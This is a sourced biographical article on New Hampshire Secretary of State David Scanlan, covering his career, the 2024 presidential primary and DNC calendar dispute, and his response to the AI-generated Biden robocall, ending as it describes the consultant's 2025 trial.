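# David Scanlan and the New Hampshire Secretary of State's Office

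## From state representative to Secretary of State, 1984 to 2022

David Scanlan, a Republican, became New Hampshire's Secretary of State, and so its chief election official, in January 2022. He had served eight terms in the state House of Representatives and worked for about two decades as deputy to the previous secretary, Bill Gardner. On 2 December 2026, state lawmakers voted 246 to 154 to replace him with Carleigh Beriont, a Democrat, out of frustration with recent Republican election laws, as Matherly reported in *Democrats elect Carleigh Beriont as N.H. Secretary of State, ousting Scanlan* (2026).

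### The office

Voters in most American states elect their secretary of state, but New Hampshire's constitution, in effect since 1784, gives the choice to the legislature. The legislature, called the General Court, has a 400-seat House and a 24-seat Senate. Article 67 of the constitution's second part, as reproduced in Justia's *Secretary, Treasurer, etc*, requires senators and representatives to choose the secretary by joint ballot in one room. Lawmakers hold this joint convention every two years in early December, after the general election. The Senate first adopts a one-sentence resolution to join the House, a formality that passed on a voice vote in both 2012 and 2014, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Members then choose the secretary by secret ballot.

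The secretary's electorate is at most 424 people, all of whom have just won elections themselves. A secretary who wants a long career has to survive changes of party control, which happen often in New Hampshire.

On its website, the office of the New Hampshire Secretary of State dates the position to 1680, when New Hampshire was a royal province. The secretary is third in line to serve as acting governor, behind the President of the Senate and the Speaker of the House. The secretary prepares the official ballots, conducts recounts and certifies election results. The constitution also makes the secretary the keeper of the state's records, and the office's divisions register businesses, regulate securities, maintain vital records such as birth and death certificates, and run the state archives. The staff also process paperwork for lobbyists, notaries, athlete agents, bonded warehouses, and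 hawkers and peddlers.

### Eight terms in the House

Scanlan earned a bachelor's degree from West Virginia University in 1978, according to Ballotpedia's *David Scanlan*. He then worked as a licensed forester before running for office, the news site InDepthNH reported in *Secretary of State Gardner Retires, Turns Reins Over To Deputy* (2022).

Scanlan won his first House seat in 1984, in a district called Grafton 11. By 2000 the district included the towns of Alexandria, Canaan, Grafton and Orange, according to *2000 State Representative General Election*, in New Hampshire Public Radio's (NHPR) database of past state elections. In 1984 he ran as the nominee of both the Republicans and the Democrats and came first of four candidates, with 2,530 votes, according to NHPR's *1984 State Representative General Election*. He held both nominations again in 1986 and finished six votes behind the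 leader, according to NHPR's *1986 State Representative General Election*. In 1990 three candidates, each with both nominations, ran for three seats, so nobody could lose, according to the same database. Democratic votes mattered to Scanlan again in 2022.

Scanlan served eight terms in the state House. He ran in nine general elections between 1984 and 2000 and won eight, according to the tally in NHPR's *David M. Scanlan*. Senator Richard Blumenthal gave the same count at a US Senate hearing in April 2024, which Iyer published as *Transcript* (2024), and said that one of the terms was as majority leader. Unbroken service from 1984 to 2002 would have made nine two-year terms.

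Scanlan lost his seat in 1996, finishing last of five candidates with 177 of 3,840 votes (NHPR, *1996 State Representative General Election*). He had led the field in 1994 with 1,007 votes (NHPR, *1994 State Representative General Election*) and led it again in 1998 with 1,032 (NHPR, *1998 State Representative General Election*). Two other men held both the Republican and Democratic nominations in 1996, so Scanlan may have run as a write-in candidate, meaning one whose name is not on the printed ballot, though the returns list him only as a Republican. He was out of the House for two years, then returned and became majority leader, the floor leader of the larger party, for the term that began in December 2000.

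### Deputy to Bill Gardner

Scanlan moved to the Secretary of State's office in 2002 and was deputy for 20 years, give or take some months. Most accounts give that figure. Some give 22 years, which would mean he started in 2000, but the New Hampshire Department of State's *Manual for the General Court* (2001) names Robert Ambrose as deputy, at a time when Scanlan was leading the House majority. The department's *Manual for the General Court* (2005) lists Ambrose as senior deputy and Scanlan as deputy.

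Article 69 of the state constitution has the secretary appoint the deputy and answer for the deputy's conduct, so Scanlan owed his post to Gardner alone. Lawmakers first elected Gardner, a Democrat, in 1976, and legislatures led by both parties kept him in office for 45 years. He began his 23rd term in December 2020, the Associated Press reported when he left. He was best known outside the state for defending the law that puts New Hampshire's presidential primary ahead of any similar contest.

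In an interview for New Hampshire Bulletin's *In secretary of state election, a contest between experience and reform*, Scanlan said he had helped oversee ten state elections and five presidential primaries as Gardner's second in command. He singled out 2020, when the office obtained emergency authority to let almost anyone worried about catching COVID-19 vote by absentee ballot. The office also handled recounts, and the 400-seat House produces many close races. In November 2022, control of the chamber depended on several of them.

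The office also advised lawmakers on election bills. Republican legislators were passing laws that asked voters for more documents to prove identity and domicile (the place a voter calls home for election purposes). Democrats said the laws would deter or disenfranchise eligible people, and they faulted Gardner and Scanlan for backing such bills, as NHPR recalled in *Former N.H. Senate Election Law chair to challenge incumbent Secretary of State*. Democrats also objected when Gardner joined President Trump's commission on voter fraud, led by Vice President Mike Pence, in 2017. After Democrats took the legislature in the 2018 election, Gardner kept his post by four votes against Colin Van Ostern, a former candidate for governor.

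Gardner defended joining the commission by saying that he knew of no evidence of fraud in New Hampshire and wanted to persuade the other members of that. On the bills, Scanlan said in the Bulletin interview that a secretary should carry out the legislature's wishes and speak up when a bill would stop election workers from doing their jobs. He argued that none of the recent laws had disrupted an election, though a court had struck down part of one. This is a fair defense of an administrator, but it does not address the Democrats' complaint, since an election can run smoothly while some eligible voters stay home because they lack a document.

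He gave a fuller defense in January 2022, in an interview with Peter Biello for NHPR's *N.H.’s new Secretary of State, on election integrity*. They discussed a Republican proposal for a form of provisional ballot, which Scanlan had helped the sponsor draft and which became law later that year as Senate Bill 418. A voter whose only proof of eligibility was an affidavit, or sworn statement, would still vote on election day, but on a numbered ballot. If the voter failed to return with documents, officials would find that ballot and subtract its votes from the count. Scanlan thought this complied with the state constitution, which he read as requiring officials to count every ballot on election day.

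Biello asked whether anyone had a rational basis for doubting New Hampshire's elections, and Scanlan replied that he saw no factual basis for disputing them. He argued for the bill on grounds of voter confidence instead. He said that voters had lost faith in results over three or four election cycles, that national rhetoric from both parties had fed the doubt, and that people who distrust elections will eventually stop voting. The first two claims are plausible, but the third had little support at the time, since the 2020 general election had drawn a record vote and Scanlan himself later boasted of record turnout in the 2022 midterm. He also told Biello that election laws ought to start with support from both parties, which is hard to reconcile with his help on a Republican bill that Democrats opposed.

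### The succession of January 2022

Gardner announced his retirement on 3 January 2022, with a year left in his term. He was 73 and said he was not leaving because of poor health or politics; he had chosen a quiet period between elections. House Speaker Sherman Packard swore Scanlan in on 10 January.

Some people doubted that Scanlan could lawfully succeed Gardner, because Article 69 lets the deputy take over on the secretary's "death, removal, or inability" and does not mention resignation. Representative Rebecca McWilliams, a Concord Democrat, objected that choosing a successor was the legislature's job, not Gardner's, as Nancy West reported for InDepthNH. Attorney General John Formella had already issued an opinion on 6 January that Scanlan could serve. His office told McWilliams that Gardner had removed himself by resigning and was now unable to serve, so the constitution required the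 deputy to exercise all the duties of the office. Earlier attorneys general had read the article the same way.

The legal argument stretches the wording a little, but otherwise the office would have had nobody in charge until lawmakers chose someone, which is what a deputy is there to prevent. McWilliams had a better point about the politics. The article has the deputy serve until a new secretary is appointed, which took eleven months, so Scanlan went into the next vote as the incumbent even though no legislature had chosen him.

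Scanlan promised continuity. He told West that his first full day in charge felt like any other day at work, and that he had stayed away from partisan events since he became deputy.

### The Special Committee on Voter Confidence

On 26 April 2022, Scanlan announced his first large initiative, a Special Committee on Voter Confidence. At the news conference, which AP covered, he said that belief in the accuracy of election results had been falling for some years, in New Hampshire and nationally, and that he wanted a very public discussion of why. He appointed eight members from both major parties and asked them to find the root causes and propose remedies, according to a member's account in NH Business Review, *The voter confidence report*.

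The committee held nine public listening sessions across the state over eight months and took statements from hundreds of people (Shalhoup, 2022). In June, Portsmouth's city clerk told the members that the office's training for election officials had improved (New Hampshire Secretary of State, 2022, minutes). Other witnesses wanted stricter rules. In August, a Mr. O'Brien asked the committee to limit absentee ballots to voters who need them and to end affidavits without documents, though he granted that the current system was good (New Hampshire Secretary of State, 2022, minutes). At the last session, in September, Charles Stewart, who heads the Election Data and Science Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that most New Hampshire voters trusted their state and local elections (NHPR, 2022). Listening sessions are a poor gauge of that trust because people with a grievance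 are more likely to attend.

In November the report stalled while the committee's members argued over how to present the unfounded claims that some of the public had brought to them (NHPR, *Voter confidence panel divided over how to handle unfounded claims*, 2022). Scanlan had appointed a member who had made false claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and Melanie Levesque, a Democrat and former state senator who was running for his job, had already warned lawmakers that the committee's recommendations would in some way advance conspiracy theories.

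The report came out on 22 December with seven of the eight members in favor. According to NHPR's *New Hampshire panel studying voter confidence issues report* (2022), the committee found no sign of fraud on a wide scale and judged that the state runs its elections well and counts the votes accurately. These findings did not support her on the main question. The Center Square's *Report finds no evidence of fraud in New Hampshire’s elections* quotes the report as saying that the system "deserves the support and confidence" of voters. Its 14 recommendations included more training and recruitment of local officials, a law to protect them from harassment, new ballot-counting devices and more post-election audits, according to AP's *A bipartisan committee assessing voter confidence in New Hampshire*. The committee partly agreed with Scanlan's premise that confidence had declined. It found that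 confidence was lower than in the past but still high, as the Concord Monitor later summarized it.

The findings were not binding, as Scanlan said that day, but he promised NHJournal and other reporters that his staff would work through them. In June 2024 he returned to the committee with a progress report, which NHPR covered in *NH Secretary of State provides update on efforts to improve voter confidence* (2024). In *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* (2024), given to a US Senate subcommittee that spring, he concluded that the state should make elections as transparent as possible and do a much better job of teaching voters about the checks in every polling place.

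### The contest with Levesque

The report appeared fifteen days after the legislature voted for secretary of state, too late to affect the result. The election, held on 7 December 2022, was the first in 46 years without Gardner as a candidate.

Levesque had served three terms in the House and one in the Senate, where she chaired the committee on election law in 2019 and 2020. She lost her Senate seat in 2020 and failed to win it back in November 2022. She told the Bulletin that Gardner and Scanlan had let the office fall behind. She wanted new ballot-counting machines and membership in the Electronic Registration Information Center, through which 33 states then compared voter rolls to catch duplicate registrations. She also planned to press for online voter registration and for automatic voter registration when residents registered a car.

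Scanlan ran on his experience and eleven months of modest improvements. He had upgraded the online business database, begun looking for a vendor to modernize the voter database, started a campaign called Invest Smart NH to make residents less vulnerable to scams, and published voter information in Spanish, French and Mandarin. He said he had no legislative priorities for the coming session.

Scanlan and Levesque disagreed mainly about what a secretary of state should do. Levesque would have used the office to argue against restrictive voting laws and for their repeal. She would have left the state's Department of Justice to defend those laws in court, though she promised to follow any law that passed. Scanlan thought policy belonged to the legislature. They also disagreed about how to deal with people who doubt election results. Scanlan, like Gardner, wanted to include them in the discussion.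 Levesque thought that putting them on an official committee made their claims seem more credible, and that they would learn more by working at the polls.

That autumn's recounts gave both Scanlan's supporters and his critics new arguments. In a House race in the Hillsborough 16 district, the Republican won the first count and the Democratic challenger won the recount. Doubts then arose over whether the recount had included all the ballots, and Scanlan ordered a second one. Democrats sued to stop it, but a judge ordered it to go ahead, and the Republican won. Senator Donna Soucy, a Manchester Democrat, criticized Scanlan over the second recount, while Representative Valerie McDonnell, a Republican from Salem, said he had shown courage in protecting people's votes. Both speeches are in Granite Memo's *David Scanlan reelected NH Secretary of State*. The court's order and a final result that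 matched the original count support Scanlan's decision to order a second recount, but they do not excuse his office for conducting a first recount that left such doubts.

Scanlan won with 237 of 413 ballots to Levesque's 175. Granite Memo calculated that more than 20 Democrats must have voted for him. Because the ballot was secret, that number can only come from subtracting the number of Republican seats from his total, and it would be higher if any Republicans were absent or voted against him. One Democrat, Senator Lou D'Allesandro of Manchester, had openly backed Scanlan by nominating him.

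## Running the first presidential primary, 2022 to 2024

The largest task of Scanlan's first elected term was the presidential primary of January 2024. New Hampshire has held a presidential primary since 1916 and has voted first since 1920. State law requires the Secretary of State to keep the primary first.

### The law and the date

The New Hampshire General Court's *653:9 Presidential Primary Election*, usually cited as RSA 653:9, is the section of the state's election code that sets the primary for the second Tuesday in March. The secretary of state selects an earlier date when that is needed to hold the primary at least seven days before any other state's "similar election." Other states now vote well before March, so in practice the secretary picks the date. The governor, the legislature and the parties have no part in the choice, and NHPR described the secretary's authority over it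 as exclusive.

The wording gives the secretary considerable discretion. The primary can take place in the election year "or the year previous," so the secretary can move it to December if other states' contests leave no suitable date in January. The section also does not define "similar election." Iowa's caucuses, which are party meetings rather than a state-run vote, have come before New Hampshire's primary for decades, and Gardner treated them as a different kind of contest.

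The law sets no deadline for announcing the date, and a secretary gains by waiting because a state that wants to vote first has to know which date to beat. If New Hampshire announced in the spring, a rival legislature could pick an earlier day, and New Hampshire would have to move again. By late autumn the rival has little time left to change its law, print ballots and book polling places, while New Hampshire's secretary can set the date alone. In 2011, for example, after Nevada's Republicans scheduled caucuses for 14 January 2012, Gardner threatened to hold the primary in December, and Nevada moved to February.

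Scanlan had less to gain by waiting in 2023, because anyone could work out the likely date. The earliest rival contest was South Carolina's Democratic primary on 3 February 2024, so New Hampshire had to vote by 27 January. Iowa's caucuses were on Monday 15 January, and for 40 years New Hampshire had voted on the Tuesday after Iowa. The only Tuesday that fitted was 23 January, according to PBS's *Biden will not be on the New Hampshire primary ballot*. The 16th would have met the letter of the law, but it would have left candidates only one day between the two contests. Scanlan still told reporters in late October that he had not decided, and he did not announce the 23 January date until 15 November. The delay had little downside and left him free to choose an earlier date if another state moved ahead of New Hampshire.

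### From filing to certification

On 24 October 2023, Scanlan held a class on how the primary works for reporters at Saint Anselm College in Manchester, which Gardner had never done. Tracy reported for InDepthNH that Scanlan wanted to answer questions before they reached him. Most of what follows comes from that session.

Candidates file with the state by paying $1,000 or submitting the signatures of ten voters from each county. The filing period for the 2024 primary ran from 11 to 27 October 2023. Scanlan compared these requirements with those in South Carolina, where he put the fee at $20,000, and Michigan, where the parties decide who is well enough known to go on the ballot and everyone else needs many signatures. Because it is easy to file in New Hampshire, the ballot is long. In 2024 it listed 21 Democrats, most of them unknown to the public.

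Nineteen days after filing closed, Scanlan set the date of the primary. His office prepared a separate ballot for each party and sent them to the towns and cities. The New Hampshire General Court's *656:29 Preparation* requires the ballots to reach local clerks by the Tuesday before the primary, which was 16 January in 2024. Each clerk then checks the contents of the package with at least one other voter present and reseals it until election day.

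Local officials do most of the work from there. New Hampshire has 13 cities, 221 towns and 26 unincorporated places, with 308 polling places among them. Voters elect the people who run the polls: a moderator, a clerk, three supervisors of the checklist (the list of registered voters) and three members of the select board, which governs the town. The select board has to find a building that has enough light, parking and voting booths and is accessible to disabled people. The supervisors serve six-year terms, and only they can add or remove names on the checklist. The secretary trains and advises these officials.

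In 2024, officials needed advice mainly on write-in votes. Before the primary, the secretary's office was expected to let them count a misspelled name if the voter's intent was clear, according to *Biden isn't on the ballot in New Hampshire's primary. Here's why* (Loffman, 2024).

On polling day, party-appointed ballot clerks sit together at the check-in table, where, Scanlan said, they keep an eye on each other. Registered Republicans and Democrats can vote only in their own party's primary. Undeclared voters, about 40 percent of the total, can take either ballot. Because people can also register at the polls, New Hampshire is exempt from the 1993 federal "motor voter" law, which requires most states to register people when they get a driver's license. Anyone may watch from outside the rail around the voting area.

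The towns also do the first count. Many small towns count every ballot by hand. Larger places use machines that separate the ballots with write-in votes, and people then read those. Local officials recruited extra volunteers in 2024 because they expected tens of thousands of write-ins. Scanlan was not worried about the delay, since the ballot had only one race on it. He told Loffman that most results would be in by 10 p.m., two hours after the last polls closed.

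Local and state police then bring the ballots to the secretary's office in the early hours. The staff sort the returns by county and party, add them up and certify a winner. The public can watch the figures go into the spreadsheets and compare them with what each town posted. Scanlan said that if his staff find something "blatantly wrong", they correct it only after the town's officials have explained what happened. This is a sensible rule, because a correction that only the state could explain would look like tampering.

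### Trump and the Fourteenth Amendment

Before filing opened, Scanlan had to say whether Donald Trump could be on the ballot. Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified just after the Civil War, bars from office anyone who swore an oath to support the US Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. In the summer of 2023, several legal scholars argued that this covered Trump because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In New Hampshire, Bryant Messner, a lawyer who had run for the US Senate in 2020 with Trump's endorsement, pressed Scanlan on the question.

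After asking Attorney General John Formella for legal advice, Scanlan announced on 13 September 2023 that he would not use the Fourteenth Amendment to keep anyone off the primary ballot. Under state law, a candidate who signs the declaration under penalty of perjury and pays the $1,000 filing fee goes on the ballot, and Scanlan found nothing in the statutes that let a secretary of state disqualify a candidate under the amendment. He thought the courts should settle the constitutional question and that a primary was the wrong place to test it. John Anthony Castro, a little-known Republican candidate from Texas, sued to keep Trump off the ballot, but a federal judge dismissed the case because Castro lacked the concrete injury needed for standing to sue.

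One could object that the Constitution binds a state official whether or not a state statute mentions it. Maine's Secretary of State, Shenna Bellows, ruled Trump ineligible that December, though Maine law gave her a formal procedure for hearing challenges and New Hampshire law gave Scanlan nothing similar. Colorado's highest court also ruled against Trump. In March 2024, after New Hampshire had voted, the US Supreme Court reversed the Colorado decision and held that states cannot enforce Section 3 against candidates for federal office. The ruling supported Scanlan's result, but on a broader ground. He had relied on a gap in New Hampshire's statutes, not on any limit to what states may do.

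### The dispute with the Democratic National Committee

The Republican Party was content with the calendar, but in 2022 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which writes the rules for choosing the Democratic nominee, was looking for an order of states that better reflected the party's diverse electorate. New Hampshire's population is close to 90 percent white. On 1 December 2022, six days before lawmakers elected Scanlan, President Biden wrote to the DNC's rules committee asking it to put South Carolina first. The full DNC agreed in February 2023, with New Hampshire and Nevada to share second place.

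Biden's letter may have decided the matter. Elaine Kamarck, a scholar of primaries and a longtime member of the rules committee, later guessed that New Hampshire would probably have ended up first without the letter. Frontloading HQ, a blog about the primary calendar, reprinted her remarks to the Nevada Independent. Biden also had a political reason to prefer South Carolina, which had rescued his campaign in 2020 after he finished fifth in New Hampshire.

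Scanlan answered that no state truly reflects the makeup of America and that New Hampshire should not apologize for its own. He thought the real point of going first was to give any candidate a chance. New Hampshire is small enough to drive across, its media market is cheap, its voters are closely divided between the parties, and the filing fee is low. He told the League of Women Voters that a candidate can run a good campaign there without much money by meeting voters in the street.

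His first argument is weak because some states are much closer than others to the demographic makeup of the country or the Democratic Party. His argument about access is better, but it concerns which candidates can afford to compete, while the DNC was deciding which voters should have the first say. A small state with a more diverse population, where campaigning is inexpensive, would address both concerns.

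New Hampshire could not easily have complied with the DNC. Scanlan had no power to ignore RSA 653:9, and the Republicans who controlled the legislature had no reason to change it for the DNC. But the US Supreme Court held in 1981 that a state cannot force a national party to seat convention delegates chosen in breach of the party's rules. The DNC could therefore decide whether the Democratic result counted, even though the state set the election date.

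Biden's campaign told the state party on the evening of Scanlan's class that he would not file. It said he wanted to take part but had to follow the party's rules as a Democratic candidate, according to the Concord Monitor's *On the Trail* (2023). He was the first president in more than 50 years to skip the New Hampshire ballot while seeking re-election. The DNC told the other candidates to stay out too and called the contest "meaningless." The state attorney general's office replied with a cease-and-desist letter accusing the DNC of voter suppression.

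In public, Scanlan was blunter than usual about national politics. He told Loffman that Biden's decision "comes across as petty" and that the state would go ahead "with or without him." If the DNC chose not to recognize the delegates, he said, "that's on them." He was right as a matter of law, but that was little comfort to Democrats deciding whether to vote.

### The write-in campaign and the result

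New Hampshire's Democrats wanted to keep their primary, and most of them also wanted Biden to win it. A loss to a minor candidate, or a poor result, would embarrass the president and give the DNC another reason to move the primary. So volunteers set out to get voters to write in his name.

The Biden campaign kept its distance. OPB's *The New Hampshire primary is a little unusual for Democrats this year* (2023) described how State Senator David Watters recruited Democrats over Zoom to hold signs at polling places, hand out cards explaining the process and write to local papers. By mid-December they had printed 500 signs. Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state party, helped start a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate), according to Axios' *Why Biden won't be on the New Hampshire primary ballot* (2024). The super PAC had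 spent about $1.25 million on mailings and advertising by the week before the vote.

To vote for Joe Biden, people had to skip 21 printed names, fill in a bubble at the bottom of the ballot and write his name next to it. Organizers were glad that his name is easy to spell. A poll by CNN and the University of New Hampshire found that 69 percent of likely Democratic primary voters planned to write him in, while 7 percent supported Representative Dean Phillips of Minnesota and 6 percent supported the author Marianne Williamson. Two days before the vote, voters received phone calls that used a faked recording of Biden's voice to urge them to stay home.

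Biden won the Democratic primary with about 79,000 write-in votes, or 64 percent. Phillips had just under 20 percent and Williamson 4 percent. In the Republican primary, Trump beat Nikki Haley, the former US ambassador to the United Nations, by 54 percent to 43.

Around 325,000 people voted in the Republican primary, a record, and around 124,000 in the Democratic one. Scanlan had forecast about 410,000 voters in all, with nearly four Republican ballots for each Democratic one. The actual ratio was closer to 2.6 to one, so he had mostly underestimated Democratic turnout. The write-in campaign is the obvious explanation, and he had said beforehand that it made turnout harder to forecast. About 4,000 Democrats switched their registration to undeclared before the October deadline, and many of them planned to vote in the Republican primary.

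The Democratic winner officially earned no delegates. But the state party held its own small contest in April 2024 to satisfy the rules, and the DNC then let New Hampshire's delegates take part in the Chicago convention. New Hampshire therefore faced almost no penalty for defying the DNC, which helps to explain the much harsher rules for 2028.

### The 2028 calendar

After lawmakers re-elected him in December 2024, Scanlan said he would "absolutely" protect the primary again (Steinhauser 2024, *On the trail*). He expected candidates from both parties to come early because no incumbent would be running in 2028. He also repeated his 2023 argument that New Hampshire is probably the last place where an average person who dreams of being president can try to make it happen.

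Nevada's Democratic chair, Daniele Monroe-Moreno, was already arguing that week against letting mostly white, college-educated or less competitive states go first. Ray Buckley, the New Hampshire chair, blamed Nevada for the turmoil over the calendar. The November result helped his case, since New Hampshire was the only early state on the Democrats' 2024 calendar that Kamala Harris carried.

The DNC raised the penalties in June 2026, before it chose the early states. The DNC (2026) announced that a state holding an unsanctioned early contest will lose all its delegates, instead of half, and pay a $270,000 fine. Candidates who break the rules cannot join DNC debates or win delegates in any early state. They must also denounce anyone who campaigns for them in an unsanctioned contest, which would rule out a repeat of 2024, when Biden stayed away and his supporters campaigned for him. Another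 new rule is meant to prevent the DNC from softening the penalties later, as it did for New Hampshire.

In August the full DNC put South Carolina first, on 22 January 2028, followed by Nevada on 1 February, New Hampshire on 8 February, and then New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia. The DNC (2026) called this the most diverse set of early states it has ever had for an open contest, with 4.6 million Black residents, 2.8 million more than in the early states of 2020. Part of that increase comes from having six early states, two of them large, instead of four. The DNC also praised the order for keeping costs down and noted that South Carolina has cheap advertising and is compact enough to travel easily, the same arguments Scanlan makes for New Hampshire.

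The two calendars conflict. If South Carolina votes on 22 January, RSA 653:9 requires New Hampshire to vote by 15 January. The last Tuesday before then is 11 January, four weeks ahead of the DNC's date. Schechter (2026) reports in *South Carolina keeps 'first in the South' slot on GOP 2028 presidential* that Republicans have kept New Hampshire in its usual place, with Iowa, New Hampshire and Nevada all ahead of South Carolina.

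In July 2026 the Democrats lacked the votes in Concord to amend the law, as Winger (2026) pointed out in *Democratic Party Rules & Bylaws Committee Issues Recommendations for Six Earliest Presidential*. That obstacle is smaller since they won both chambers in November, but the state's Democrats have shown no wish to use their majority to amend the law. After the August vote, New Hampshire's political leaders vowed to hold the first primary anyway, according to Catalini and Barrow (2026) in *Democrats' approve 2028 presidential calendar that puts South Carolina in lead spot*. Representative Joe Sweeney, a Salem Republican, went further and began drafting a bill to make each national party chair certify that the party recognizes the state's primary, according to WZID's *New Hampshire Republicans push back against DNC’s primary plans* (2026). The bill is less likely to pass now that his party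 is in the minority.

The political scientist Josh Putnam estimates in *Defiant or disappointed?* (2026) that states have until roughly the second half of 2027 to respond to the new rules. Carleigh Beriont, a Democrat whose term as secretary of state runs until December 2028, will choose New Hampshire's date instead of Scanlan. Unless lawmakers change the law, she will have to schedule a primary that her party's national committee has promised to punish.

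## The faked Biden call and Scanlan's views on AI in elections

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before the primary, reporters began phoning Scanlan about a robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded message to many people. The recording sounded like President Biden. In April, Scanlan told a US Senate subcommittee that he had known nothing about the call and had gone to bed wondering what was going on. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025) is the printed record of that hearing.

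The voice was a deepfake, meaning audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), from a later lawsuit, reproduces the message. The message used one of Biden's pet phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told Democrats to save their votes for November because voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. People who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

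Whoever sent the call had also spoofed the caller ID, so it appeared to come from the number of Kathy Sullivan, the former state Democratic chair who had helped start the super PAC behind the Biden write-in campaign. Acquaintances phoned her to ask what the message meant. She worked out what had happened and reported it to the attorney general, who opened an investigation.

Scanlan conferred with the attorney general's office early on Monday. They agreed that the call was an illegal attempt at voter suppression, and Scanlan, Attorney General John Formella and Governor Chris Sununu all told voters to ignore it and go to the polls. The warning spread quickly because the national press was already in the state and, according to Scanlan, had little else to report. Few elections have that advantage, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that there might be no reporter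 to expose a deepfake in a city council race.

The attorney general's office traced the call to Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, who admitted ordering it. He had paid a street magician $150 to make the recording. According to Watkins in *Artificial intelligence in elections generates apprehension and acceptance*, Kramer was then working for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger in the primary, whose campaign paid him more than $250,000 and denied any part in the call. Kramer said he wanted to alert the public to the dangers of AI, but Sullivan asked why, if so, he had spoofed her number.

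### Turnout and the effect of the call

Scanlan told the senators that between 5,000 and 25,000 voters had received the call, an estimate from the attorney general's office. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, later put the number at nearly 10,000. Scanlan said the call did not seem to have affected the election, because turnout was a record for a Democratic primary in which a sitting president was seeking a second term.

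High turnout cannot show whether the call kept people from voting, because nobody knows how many would have voted without it. Suppose the call kept one in ten of 10,000 recipients home. That would be 1,000 lost votes, less than 1 percent of the roughly 124,000 cast in the Democratic primary. A loss that small would not be noticeable in the turnout figures, because the write-in campaign was raising turnout at the same time and Scanlan's own forecast for the Democratic primary had been about 40,000 too low.

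Scanlan conceded the point when Blumenthal raised it, saying, "We truly don't know what the impact was." His written testimony had already acknowledged that it was hard to know whether anyone had stayed home. But he cited turnout again that October in an interview with Watkins (2024), *How to avoid misinformation around the elections*, and said he doubted many voters had been fooled. He also said the call had not changed the outcome of the primary. He was right, though the vote margin is better evidence of that than turnout. Biden beat Phillips by more than 50,000 votes, at least twice the highest estimate of the number of calls.

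### The Senate testimony

The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing on 16 April 2024. The other three witnesses ran companies that make or detect synthetic media. Scanlan testified as the election official who had just dealt with a deepfake, and he discussed only elections. His written statement described AI as the latest in a series of problems for election officials, after misinformation in 2016, cybersecurity in 2018, the pandemic in 2020 and public suspicion in 2022.

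Scanlan mainly argued that the crime was attempted voter suppression. He wrote that AI was "only a tool to accomplish the goal," since a live impersonator could have done the same. He told the senators that, looking back, the call was "kind of primitive."

This is true of a recorded message, which needs only one good performance, but less true of a fake voice that holds live conversations, because a campaign could not hire enough impressionists to talk to thousands of people. Ben Colman, the head of the detection company Reality Defender, described such a voice at the same hearing, saying it could pose as a voter's boss or spouse, or tell an election official that a precinct has moved.

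Scanlan thought AI had changed something, and he worried that a person with little experience of the technology had made the call so easily. He asked the senators to imagine a similar fake made with video. It could show a candidate in a compromising situation that never happened, or an election official giving voters false instructions.

Scanlan wrote that any message to voters that contains AI-generated content should carry a disclosure. Taken literally, this would cover a leaflet that a campaign drafted with a chatbot, which goes far beyond the fakes he was worried about. He wanted the law to protect election officials as well as candidates, because voters rely on officials for accurate information. He also wanted to allow parody. He had seen funny AI videos of politicians that were obviously fake, and he thought the law should target content that is "intentionally deceptive and malicious."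 That standard leaves open how to treat parody that some viewers believe is real.

Scanlan expected fakes in a national election to come from foreign actors or others operating nationally, and he wanted uniform rules and federal power to stop them. For local incidents, he welcomed federal help but thought states should remain responsible for prosecution. The Biden call does not fit neatly into either category because it reached voters in a single state but concerned a presidential race, and a Louisiana consultant sent it with the help of two Texas companies.

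Scanlan brought up voter education in most of his answers. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that it was happening in time, since voters usually learn about a fake after it has reached them. Scanlan said New Hampshire was trying to raise awareness beforehand and that he did not know what more it could do. He admitted that he did not know how to deal with a very realistic fake in real time. This is the weak point in his approach, which depends on officials hearing about a fake early enough to warn people.

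He also said that AI could "bring down an election." When Blumenthal asked him to expand, Scanlan said that if one election even appeared to break down, voters would doubt later results and stop taking part. He had made much the same argument in 2022, when he set up his Special Committee on Voter Confidence. The robocall did not cause such a loss of confidence. In a University of New Hampshire poll after the November 2024 election, 91 percent of residents were very or somewhat confident that their vote had been counted accurately. But the robocall was a weak test of his argument, because officials exposed it within a day and it did not affect the vote count.

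Scanlan said nothing about how governments should regulate AI companies. Blumenthal outlined a plan he and Senator Josh Hawley had drawn up, under which an independent body would license AI models and test them before release. Blumenthal said he assumed all four witnesses would support something like it. Two of the company heads answered at length, but Scanlan did not respond. He also did not address the senators' proposals to make technology companies liable for deepfakes. Nobody put these questions to him individually, so his silence is not evidence of a position.

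### The trial of Steve Kramer

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island asked the witnesses where the criminal law had gaps. Scanlan replied that New Hampshire was probably the first state to investigate an election deepfake with a view to prosecution, and that finding the gaps would take that experience. He offered to report back when the case was over.

Five weeks later, the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate, one of each for every resident named in the case as having received the call. The felony carried up to seven years in prison. When the case reached a jury in Belknap County in June 2025, it included 11 charges of each kind.

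Kramer testified that he had made it his New Year's resolution to do something about unregulated AI in campaigns, and that the call was going to be his "one good deed this year," according to Ramer in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. His lawyers also made two legal arguments that arose from New Hampshire's dispute with the DNC. They said the voter suppression law did not apply because the DNC had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. They also said Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden had not filed for the primary and the message never named him.

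The Nashua Telegraph (2025) reported that prosecutors had tried before the trial to keep the straw poll argument from the jury. The argument looks legally weak because a state statute requires the primary, but the DNC had called the contest "meaningless."

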